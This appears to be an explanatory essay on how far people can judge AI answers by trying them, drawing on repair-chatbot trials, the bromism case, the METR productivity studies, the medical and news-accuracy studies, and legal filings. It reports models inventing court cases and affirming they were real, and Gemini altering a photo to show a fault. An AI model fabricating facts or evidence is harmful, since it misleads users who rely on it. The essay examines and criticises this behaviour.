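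The rate varies greatly between models. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that, in a large collection of human-graded proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only about 8 per cent when the whole proof had to be valid as well as the answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a gap of about 16 percentage points between right answers and right reasoning, and a wider gap in larger models. In its own tests, however, the gap was smaller for the best and largest models. Guo and colleagues' figure of one half is therefore probably too pessimistic for current models, though all these studies used different problems and standards.

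A mistake in a model's working also doesn't necessarily invalidate its argument for the answer. Reasoning models write long drafts in which they try and abandon ideas. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps led to which and found that most errors were not used to derive the final answer. Someone who spots a mistake in the draft should check whether the answer depends on it.

Knowing that an answer is right makes it harder to judge the reasoning behind it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models solutions with valid answers and deliberately damaged reasoning. Some solutions had steps missing or out of order, some relied on information the problem did not give, and some argued in a circle. The models could solve at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems. But GPT-5 recognised the reasoning as flawed only 51.6 per cent of the time, and the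 best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 83.4 per cent of the time. When judging one circular solution, GPT-6 Astra credited the student with an equation that the student had not written.

Sun and colleagues also ran the test on 195 people, using easier problems. The participants solved 80.8 per cent of the problems and detected 74.5 per cent of the flawed solutions, a much smaller drop than the models showed. Some of the flaws are debatable, since a reader can often fill in a missing step, and people did little better than chance on those. But the final answer clearly influenced the models. When the researchers replaced the internal signals produced by a valid final answer in open models with those produced by an invalid one, the models often reversed their verdict on the reasoning.

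By analogy, if a user tells a model that the new pump worked and asks whether the diagnosis was right, the model may well say yes without good grounds. A better question is what else could have made the machine drain.

### Tests of AI repair advice

The most favourable verdict on AI repair advice comes from someone who only read it. Auto Express' *Car-tifical intelligence?* describes a comparison organised by a vehicle-scrappage firm, in which a workshop manager, Tim Singer, rated answers about car faults from ChatGPT, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft Copilot for safety, legality, accuracy and helpfulness. He preferred ChatGPT and said that nothing in the answers would cause users problems. An experienced mechanic can spot dangerous or silly advice by reading it. But nobody repaired a car by following the answers, so we can't tell from the ratings how often the advice would have led an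 owner to the actual fault.

*Can AI Accurately Diagnose Car Problems?* (Schmid, 2026) describes a mechanic's test on a real car, in which the YouTube channel Royalty Auto Service asked ChatGPT about a 2016 Honda Civic that would not start. ChatGPT eventually concluded that the car needed a new ignition switch, but it never suggested checking whether electricity was reaching the switch. If a blown fuse had cut the supply, a new switch would have been a waste of money.

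iFixit, a company that publishes repair guides, built a chatbot called FixBot for this kind of work. iFixit's *Introducing FixBot* mentions a washing machine that won't drain as a typical problem, and explains that FixBot draws on 125,000 guides and that the company tests it against thousands of real repair questions. In December 2025 The Verge published a trial by a journalist with three jobs to do at home, Hollister, in *I couldn’t fix it with iFixit’s AI FixBot*.

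Hollister's simplest job was modifying a Nintendo 64 games console, for which iFixit already had a guide. FixBot helped him open it but did not warn him that two loose feet would fall out. When the case would not close, FixBot suggested several wrong causes, and Hollister found the right one himself: the power button was out of line with the switch beneath it. His heat pump seemed to recover after he cleaned its filters, one item on a long list from FixBot. Before telling FixBot this, he gave it the heat pump's exact model and continued the diagnosis. FixBot eventually recommended a technician without asking whether he had cleaned the filters.

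The third job was an old Sony television that came on only when he nudged the power cord, because the cord was broken. FixBot told him to take out the main circuit board and remelt its solder, although the power circuitry was not on that board. It also claimed to see signs of a cracked joint in a photograph in which an expert found nothing wrong. Hollister did not follow this advice, and had not finished the repair when he wrote the article. If he had remelted the solder, he would probably have moved the cord while putting the television back together. The set might then have come on, and he would have thought the solder had fixed it.

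iFixit's chief executive told Hollister that FixBot had already assisted with 15,000 successful repairs. Without the number of failed ones, this gives no success rate.

Other published cases are mostly individual stories. In *Claude diagnosed my washing machine problem in minutes*, for example, Sood (2026) credits Claude with saving a washing machine from replacement. Such stories can show why the advice works or fails, but not how often it works, because people are more likely to write about a triumph or a disaster than an ordinary repair.

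*adventures in LLM-based home maintenance* (2026) describes a blogger's toilet that had flushed weakly for years. Claude suggested a test with a bucket of water. The toilet then flushed strongly, which suggested that the problem was in the jet that feeds water into the bowl rather than in the drain. The blogger followed Claude's instructions for the jet, and this fixed the problem. Because the test came before the repair and distinguished between two possible causes, the blogger has good reason to believe the explanation as well as the result.

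The microwave was harder to fix. Claude attributed the fault to a high-voltage diode, and a meter confirmed that the diode was faulty, but replacing it made no difference. The blogger spent hours testing the other parts Claude had named and found no faults. The blogger then found a fuse on the circuit diagram that Claude had never mentioned, and replacing that as well made the microwave work. Claude's diagnosis was true but incomplete, and it had narrowed the search, as the inherited theories about the wheel had. The blogger had studied electrical engineering. For people without that training, this repair is best left to a professional, because a microwave's capacitor can hold a lethal charge.

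A photograph is a poor substitute for such measurements. Collins (2026), in *I don't understand how this happens*, reports that a user asked Gemini to mark the fault in a picture of a broken dryer, and Gemini edited the picture to add a fault. Gemini had claimed that the heating coil was broken, according to Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта опасность нейросетей для ремонта бытовой техники* (2026), but the user could not see the break and asked for an arrow. The new image showed both an arrow and a broken coil. People discussing the case online recommended testing the heating element with a meter before buying parts.

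## Reading outcomes that are late, noisy or harmful

Someone who follows advice on fixing a washing machine can usually tell within minutes whether it drains, even if they don't know why. Advice about health, money or work seldom produces such a clear result. People can act on it and still learn little, because the outcome arrives months later, varies for unrelated reasons, or leaves them unsure what would have happened otherwise. Sometimes trying bad advice even once causes harm.

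### Results that arrive months later

In August 2025 the journal *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet because he worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Doctors once gave bromide as a sedative, but long overuse leads to bromism, a form of poisoning that can cause paranoia and hallucinations.

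At the end of the three months, the man went to a hospital emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He did not at first mention any medicines or supplements, and his physical examination was normal. El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025), which reprints part of the report, gives his chloride level as 126 millimoles per litre, against a normal range of 98 to 108. He had been avoiding chloride, so the reading was probably high because many laboratory instruments register bromide as chloride. He then began to hallucinate, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. According to Psychiatric Times (2025), the doctors did not recognise bromism from the laboratory results until they knew about his long exposure.

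He presumably saw no reason to stop during those months, so each uneventful week was a false pass. A short trial would not have helped, because the body removes bromide slowly, with a half-life of about 12 days. In someone who takes the same amount every day, bromide builds up to only a third of its eventual level after a week and takes about two months to come close to it. When the harm came, it also affected the judgement he needed to trace its cause, and although he correctly suspected poison, he blamed the neighbour.

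BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that the doctors could not verify what ChatGPT told the patient. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, but he may have asked something different. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so he may have read a correct answer about cleaning and applied it to food. The danger of eating bromide was already known. In the early twentieth century, doctors linked bromism, or bromide poisoning, to nearly a tenth of psychiatric admissions. A pharmacist could probably have told him what would happen before he tried it.

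### Results that vary for other reasons

Even a result that comes quickly is hard to interpret if it also varies from day to day for other reasons. Suppose a user sleeps badly on four nights in ten, and a model suggests giving up afternoon coffee. This will reduce the bad nights to two in ten if coffee is to blame, and leave them at four in ten if it isn't.

| Length of trial | What counts as a pass | Chance of a pass if coffee is to blame | Chance of a pass if it is not |
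|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nights | At most 1 bad night | 58% | 16% |
| 28 nights | At most 7 bad nights | 82% | 7% |

Passing a one-week trial multiplies the odds that the advice is right by 3.6, while passing a four-week trial multiplies them by 11. The calculation assumes that one bad night does not make the next more likely. If bad nights do cluster, the user needs a longer trial.

Outcomes can also mislead because people tend to ask for help after a bad spell, and most bad spells end by themselves. After a week with five bad nights, this user can expect about three the next week, even without changing anything.

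The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if it provides accurate, reliable feedback, and wicked if the feedback is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) repeats his example of a meteorologist, who knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current information and soon finds out whether a forecast was right. Hogarth and two colleagues later defined a kind environment as one where the information people learn from closely matches the situation in which they use it, a definition Brooker quotes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019). If someone tests the coffee advice on holiday and then relies on it during a stressful month at work, the two situations do not match closely.

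Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein studied the skill of experts such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the person must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Luck can still affect the outcome, as in poker, where good moves improve a player's chances without guaranteeing a win. A person's confidence in a judgement is not a reliable sign that it is right.

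A programmer who has run hundreds of a model's scripts may therefore develop a good sense of which ones to distrust, at least for faults that produce visible errors, but someone who has tried three of its sleep remedies hasn't had the chance to learn which remedies to distrust, even if they feel sure.

Acting on a judgement can also produce the evidence for it. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease.

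Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth described a more ordinary distortion in 1978. People usually see results only for the options they choose, so they can have a high success rate without any skill. Suppose 80 of 100 job applicants would do the job well, and a firm hires the 20 that a model recommends. Even if the model picks at random, about 16 of the 20 hires should do well.

| | Would do well | Would do badly |
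|---|---|---|
| Hired | 16 | 4 |
| Turned away | 64 | 16 |

The firm sees only the first row, in which 80 per cent of its new staff succeed. The people it turned away would have succeeded just as often, so the model's advice looks better than it is. Even a model that preferred weaker candidates could pick 14 good ones out of 20. If the firm also trains its new staff, and two of the four who would have done badly succeed as a result, the success rate rises to 90 per cent even though the model still has no skill. To find out whether the model helps, the firm would have to hire some suitable applicants at random, or learn how the people it rejected did in similar jobs elsewhere.

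### Results with nothing to compare

A programmer who has finished a task with a model's help cannot go back and do it for the first time without the model. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment that addresses this problem. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects that the developers had worked on for five years on average. The developers first estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools for that task. The tools were mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

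Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent.

The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they did each task only once, so they could not compare how long it took with and without AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing requests, waiting and reviewing the output. Typing less may have felt like saving time, although the trial did not establish this.

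The slowdown itself is a poor guide to current tools. The models tested are old, and the developers knew their large, mature projects unusually well, which left less for a model to add. Becker and colleagues thought people starting small projects or working on unfamiliar code might already have been much faster with AI.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In the results below, a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

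| Trial | Change in time when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks where AI was likely to help most, so it probably understates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was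 probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but its data give only very weak evidence of how much.

Surveys avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI, but respondents have to imagine how they would have done without it. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people may use AI for tasks that hardly matter. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

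A model can instead estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) did this for the coding tasks of seven staff members. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

By November 2026 METR was piloting another approach. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all worked on the same task and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so the pilot measures how much more one model helps than the other, but not how much either helps compared with no AI.

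Economists use the term credence goods for goods and services whose quality buyers often cannot judge even after using them. Darby and Karni introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives repair services as a typical example. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that if a garage replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work just as well as they would if the old ones had been faulty. A later failure can be equally hard to interpret. A wisdom tooth that was healthy at the last check-up may start to hurt, so the pain does not prove that the dentist missed something.

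A model's advice on car repair has the same problem. Suppose an owner describes a squeal and the model recommends new brake pads. The car stops well afterwards, but it might have done so for another year on the old pads. Unlike the washing machine, which had a real fault that one of several changes cured, the car may have had no fault at all. A chatbot usually can't profit from unnecessary work as a garage can, but the owner still can't judge its advice by driving the car. They would have to measure the old pads against the manufacturer's limit before replacing them.

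### Advice whose first failure does the damage

Replacing brake pads unnecessarily wastes money, but following bad medical advice can cause permanent harm. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues studied such advice safely by using invented patients. *Nature Medicine* published their trial, led from the University of Oxford, in February 2026.

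The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, each received one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so all three models are now more than two years old and far behind current ones.

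| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course about as often as the people using models, and was more likely to name a relevant condition.

Part of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out information the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Each model mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its conversations, but many users then left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of these were right. In the users' final lists, 38.7 per cent were right,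 so users had little success in picking out the good suggestions.

Bad advice was hard to notice because each user saw only one conversation. In a scenario about a bleed around the brain, which is an emergency, two people told GPT-4o they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room. It told the other, who had also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care. The first person had no obvious way of knowing that this detail mattered.

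Some users judged the advice by its tone, including one who wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The patients were invented, so users never saw an outcome that could have shown them they were wrong. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though their choices had been no better.

One participant seems to have partly checked the model's suggestions by holding back some facts and later testing the suggestions against them. This is sensible with a written case, because a wrong diagnosis may not fit the facts held back. It is dangerous with a real illness, since one of those facts might be what makes the case an emergency.

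Newer models would probably do better on the scenarios when working alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Testing with simulated patients would not settle this, because when GPT-4o played the patients, it named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did with the same models.

Someone with a headache who follows advice to lie down in a dark room is testing that advice. If the headache goes away, this is weak evidence that the advice was right, because most headaches go away anyway. If the advice was wrong, the person may die. An unnecessary trip to hospital might take an evening, so it makes sense to go even if a brain bleed is unlikely.

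### Deciding whether and how to try

The following procedure is a matter of judgement, although the trials above support parts of it.

1. Do not try the advice if a plausible failure would be serious and you could not undo it. This rules out eating chemicals that are not sold as food, changing a prescribed medicine without asking, working on gas pipes or live wiring, and waiting at home with symptoms that might be an emergency. Ask someone qualified, or find out what happened to people who have already tried it. After the bromide case, an OpenAI spokesperson referred Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* to terms stating that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

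2. If failure would be tolerable, start small and keep a way back. Change one thing at a time, use a copy or a small sum of money, and keep the old part or a note of the old settings. Find out how long the effect should take to appear, and make the trial at least that long. A small start does not make a substance safe if it builds up in the body.

3. Before starting, write down what you expect, when you expect it, what would count as a fail and what would make you stop early. For the coffee advice, the note might read: "No coffee after noon for 28 nights. Pass: seven bad nights or fewer. Record each night the next morning." Add anything else that could produce the same result, such as a holiday or a new mattress, and try to keep it out of the trial. For work tasks, estimate the time with and without the model, as METR's developers did, and then measure it.

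4. Use a control if the outcome varies by itself or would probably improve anyway. A drum that has held water for two days hardly needs one, but sleep, back pain and working speed do. To test whether a model saves time, list the tasks first, toss a coin for each one, and count them all, including those you wish you had left out. Twenty tasks will reveal only a very large effect. METR's first trial had 246 and still left a range from 2 to 39 per cent, and with twenty similar tasks the range would be about three and a half times as wide. If a proper comparison would take more effort than the answer is worth, use the model if you like working with it, but don't count the time you think it saves when planning a deadline.

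## Recognising answers that use will never test

Someone can test whether a model saves them time by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use it. No such trial can show why a medieval port declined or whether eating meat is wrong. Many answers never lead to a result that could prove them wrong, for reasons that vary by question.

| Why use provides no test | Example | What a test would take |
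|---|---|---|
| No outcome exists | Must a daughter keep a promise to her father after his death? | Nothing anyone could observe would settle it |
| The events are past | Why did the medieval port decline? | Records that happen to survive, such as customs accounts |
| The outcome is decades away | Will the sea have reached this house by 2070? | More than forty years of waiting |
| The decision comes only once | Should a 45-year-old accountant retrain as a nurse? | Seeing how life would have gone in the old job |
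| The reader never tries it | Does a teaspoon in the neck of an open bottle keep sparkling wine fizzy? | Two bottles and one night |

Many philosophical questions have no outcome to observe. The daughter will see what follows from keeping her promise, such as an unsold house with a leaking roof, but that won't show whether she owed it to him. The accountant sees an outcome but has nothing to compare it with, because five happy years on a ward don't show that the old job would have been worse. The teaspoon doesn't preserve the wine's fizz, but cold wine keeps much of its fizz overnight anyway, so someone who always uses the spoon can go on believing in it until they leave a second bottle without one.

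Whether use can test an answer depends on the reader as well as the subject. A historian who knows the port's accounts can check the story about silt, while the walking group probably can't. A single reply can also mix claims that are easy to check with claims that aren't. An answer about the house might say that the council built a sea wall in 1987, which the owner can confirm with a phone call, and then give a forecast for 2070. It helps to ask what the reader would notice, and by when, if each claim were false. If the reader would notice nothing, using the claim won't test it.

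### Why a false answer can last

The person who tells the false story about the port loses nothing by it, unlike the user of a faulty renaming script, who loses photographs. Even if people at dinner enjoy the story, their enjoyment is no evidence that it is true.

The teller may still become more confident. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked people to rate how likely statements were to be true, on three occasions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for repeated statements, whether true or false. If the walking group also puts its leaflet online, a model that searches the web may find it and cite it. Someone who double-checks the story will then find what looks like a second source but only repeats the first.

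People sometimes hold mistaken beliefs that harm others but not themselves. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters are in this position. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses next to nothing by being wrong about trade policy, even if the country loses a lot.

Checking the story would take the walker an afternoon in the record office and bring no practical benefit, so leaving it unchecked is often reasonable. But it is a mistake to assume that errors nobody has noticed did not happen. Suppose a user gets 100 scripts and 100 historical explanations from a model, and 20 of each are wrong. Fifteen of the wrong scripts crash, but none of the wrong explanations causes any trouble. The user will conclude that the model is better at history than at programming.

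### What a reader could find out first-hand

Landes asks whether people can learn anything from a speaker who doesn't care about the truth. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he calls such speech "bullshit", and he accepts for the sake of argument that everything a language model produces is bullshit. It is easier to learn from a liar, and Landes gives the example of a friend who wants everyone to think he is an insomniac and always understates how long he slept. If the friend says he slept three hours, a listener who knows his habit can infer that he slept longer. But if the friend has no idea how long he slept and just picks a low number, the listener can infer nothing.

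In another of Landes's examples, two people in Chicago are looking at Monet's paintings of haystacks. One of them is bored and, to sound clever, remarks that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. The other studies the village for a few minutes and decides the remark is right. When the first admits to having made it up, the second can reply that it makes no difference, because the evidence is in the painting. If the second had simply believed the remark, the confession would have left them with no reason to think it true.

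The listener can look at the painting on the wall, but nobody can go back and watch the friend sleep. Landes uses "epistemic reach" for what a person could find out first-hand with enough motivation, time and effort. His own reach includes whether the horses in a neighbour's pasture are grazing, which he could learn by looking out of the window, and experimental physics, which would take him years of training. He concludes that people can use models responsibly if they keep to matters they can check for themselves, such as computer code.

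This explains well why an unreliable source can still be useful, but epistemic reach covers what a person could check, and most people check very little of it. Anyone with two bottles could test the teaspoon claim, yet people have repeated it for decades without opening the second bottle. Someone who wants to rely on an answer has to check it, as the second visitor did.

Landes may also be too pessimistic about answers that a person cannot test by using them. He adopts a picture of models that he calls extremely cynical, to show that people can learn from models even if that picture is right. But if a model is right about four in five questions of a certain kind, its answer to the next one is evidence even if nobody checks it, unlike the friend's made-up number. To know how often the model is right, though, somebody has to have checked a sample of similar answers.

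### Checking a moral argument by reasoning

Landes includes moral questions among those whose answers we can check. If a model produces an argument against eating meat, he writes, we can use our own reasoning and moral faculties to judge whether it is any good.

Reasoning can expose a bad argument. Suppose the model gives this argument: causing unnecessary suffering is wrong, eating meat causes suffering, so eating meat is wrong. A careful reader will notice that the word "unnecessary" is missing from the second step. If the model puts it back, the reader can test the principle on other cases, such as whether it also forbids keeping a cat that kills birds.

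But an argument that survives all this has only been shown to be consistent with what the reader already believed. Joe Carlsmith writes in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that in fields such as philosophy, people think, argue and arrive at a view, and then "that's it". They never get to see the answer. Landes recalls that GPT-4o once gave him such apt advice about a moral dilemma that he said "oh" aloud and stopped feeling uncertain. Nothing that happened afterwards could have shown him that the advice was wrong, and an equally apt argument for the other side might have had the same effect.

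We can get a rough idea of how often this check fails from how much careful people disagree. Philosophers check arguments for a living, yet in a 2020 survey of them by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 48 per cent favoured eating meat and other animal products, 26 per cent favoured vegetarianism and 18 per cent veganism. If one of these positions is right, at least 44 per cent of the philosophers chose a wrong one.

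Carlsmith adds that philosophers agree reasonably well on which work is good, but much less on which answers are true. That seems the right way to divide Landes's claim. A reader can often tell whether a moral argument is good, and so can learn from a model that produces a good one. But a good argument can have a false conclusion, and no practical test will reveal the error. The objection doesn't apply to all reasoning, since mathematicians also work by thinking and mostly agree on what they have proved. They have strict rules for what counts as a valid step, which moral arguments lack.

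### Two projects, one of them corrected

In an online discussion from around the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, one participant described setting up a recording studio and asking models how to change a camera's settings or use a particular microphone. The participant estimated that the models invented menus and similar details about half the time. These errors hardly mattered, because the participant kept correcting the models with photographs of the actual screen, and the models were good enough at the basics to work from there. The participant doubted that some such projects would have been possible without the models.

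The same participant had also spent a day reading about data-centre security with a model's help, and felt fairly sure of understanding the subject in outline, if not in every detail. This time there was no screen to photograph, so the participant would have felt about as sure even if the model had invented as much about guards and locks as it had about camera menus.

Two others in the discussion had checked the answers they got. One had relied heavily on models for a research project in February 2025, later read more on parts of the subject without them, and concluded that they had left a very misleading overall picture. The other was so alarmed by spot checks that they now used models only to find things that people had written. A third person pointed out that someone who doesn't know much about seventeenth-century Spain will usually admit this when asked about it, while a model tends to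 give an answer that is vague or wrong but satisfying.

The first participant replied that nobody double-checks every conversation with another person, and that we should trust a model somewhat less than a colleague, but in fundamentally the same way. The participant argued that models may make up details but won't invent a whole false account of how bankruptcy law works, and that they had improved a great deal in the previous six months.

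Unchecked testimony is still evidence, so treating a model as a slightly worse colleague is sensible in principle. But people know how far to trust a colleague because they have seen that colleague be right or wrong. They need similar experience with a model to know how far to discount its answers, and a day of reading those answers without correction doesn't provide it. The February project also counts directly against the idea that only details go wrong, although it involved older models and is one person's recollection. Someone studying data-centre security out of curiosity can accept the risk, but someone about to specify the locks or publish the result as fact can't.

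### Answers about the news

Most people who ask a chatbot about the news only remember the answer or pass it on, so somebody has to check the answers deliberately to find out how often they are wrong. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news.

Public broadcasters did this in 2025. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union describes how journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. A companion guide from the EBU and BBC puts the number of answers at more than 3,000 and dates the assessment to June and July 2025. The press release from the EBU (2025) gives these results:

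| Finding | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Serious problems with sources (missing, misleading or incorrect) | 31% |
| Major problems with accuracy, including invented or outdated details | 20% |
| At least one significant issue, Gemini only | 76% |

The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope months after his death.

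An accurate answer could still count towards the headline figure of 45 per cent if it credited the wrong outlet, so 20 per cent is the more relevant number for a reader who only wants the facts. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because they were judging how other companies' products treated journalism like their own. The assistants were already improving. When the EBU and BBC compared the BBC's part of the study with an earlier study, the share of answers with a significant issue had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent.

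Chatbots have done better in more recent tests, but those tests measure different things. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, which used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

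For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases a model's answers were inconsistent with each other, and someone who asks only once cannot see that the answer will change the next day.

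Links to sources help only readers who open them. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, describes an Ipsos study for a British publishers' association in which only 26 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would click on any of the media links in an answer. These are stated intentions, collected for an industry that loses money when people don't click, but they suggest that most readers would not notice if a link led to the wrong article.

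### When an opponent does the checking

Lawyers have opponents with a strong reason to look up their sources. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued an airline, and his lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. The airline's lawyers needed to respond to the document, so they searched for the decisions, could not find them and told the court. In June 2023 the judge fined the man's two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

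In this case the other side knew where to look, had the databases to check and stood to gain from finding a mistake. The same invention in a leaflet about legal history might have gone unnoticed for years. By the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of court cases involving material that models had made up. His list includes only inventions that somebody caught, so it can't show how many were missed.

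Opposing lawyers sometimes miss fabricated quotations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in 2025, 21 of the 23 case quotations in one side's opening brief were fabricated. The court noticed, but the other side had not. The judges fined the lawyer responsible $10,000 but declined to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because its lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications.

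Even a diligent opponent mainly tests whether a cited case exists and supports what the lawyer claims. A document with flawless citations can still rest on a poor reading of the law. A judge hears both sides and decides whether the reading is sound, but the judge also reaches that decision by reasoning, and appeal courts sometimes overturn it.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Experts often have to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Chenglei Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how much such judgements change once the ideas have been tried. In an earlier study, Si and colleagues had found that experts rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, factuality and coding.

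For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random from their preferred topics. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers did not know which they had. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. A panel of 58 experts, who also did not know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the papers and code. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

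| | Human ideas, before | Model ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work and lower on every measure after it. When each idea counts once, the model's lead before the work was statistically significant but the human lead after it was not, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better. However, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more. Their effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points, compared with 0.05 for the human ideas.

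Si and colleagues looked for faults in the trial that could explain this. The researchers had changed only experimental details, about three per idea in both groups, and reviewers thought they had followed both kinds of idea equally faithfully. The model often proposed large studies with human judges, which reviewers found exciting but the researchers could not afford. The researchers removed the human judges from six of its ideas for this reason, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

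A better explanation is that the first reviewers had assumed success. One wrote of a model's idea, "This is pretty hard to predict", and scored it on the assumption that the experiments would work. Once the experiments had been run, reviewers could see that a method had barely improved on a simple alternative, as well as missing comparisons and high running costs that almost nobody had raised before. The way the system chose its ideas may also have contributed, because picking the most attractive of thousands of ideas tends to select some that look better than they are. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 starting ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

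Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the scores of a current model's ideas might fall less. The scores after the work were also still opinions, though better informed. In most cases, the scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated, which is more worrying for ideas that nobody carries out. Among the model's ideas, those that had seemed most exciting even tended to be less exciting afterwards. Without the hundred hours of work, a reader would have had only the first scores, and good grounds for preferring the model's ideas.

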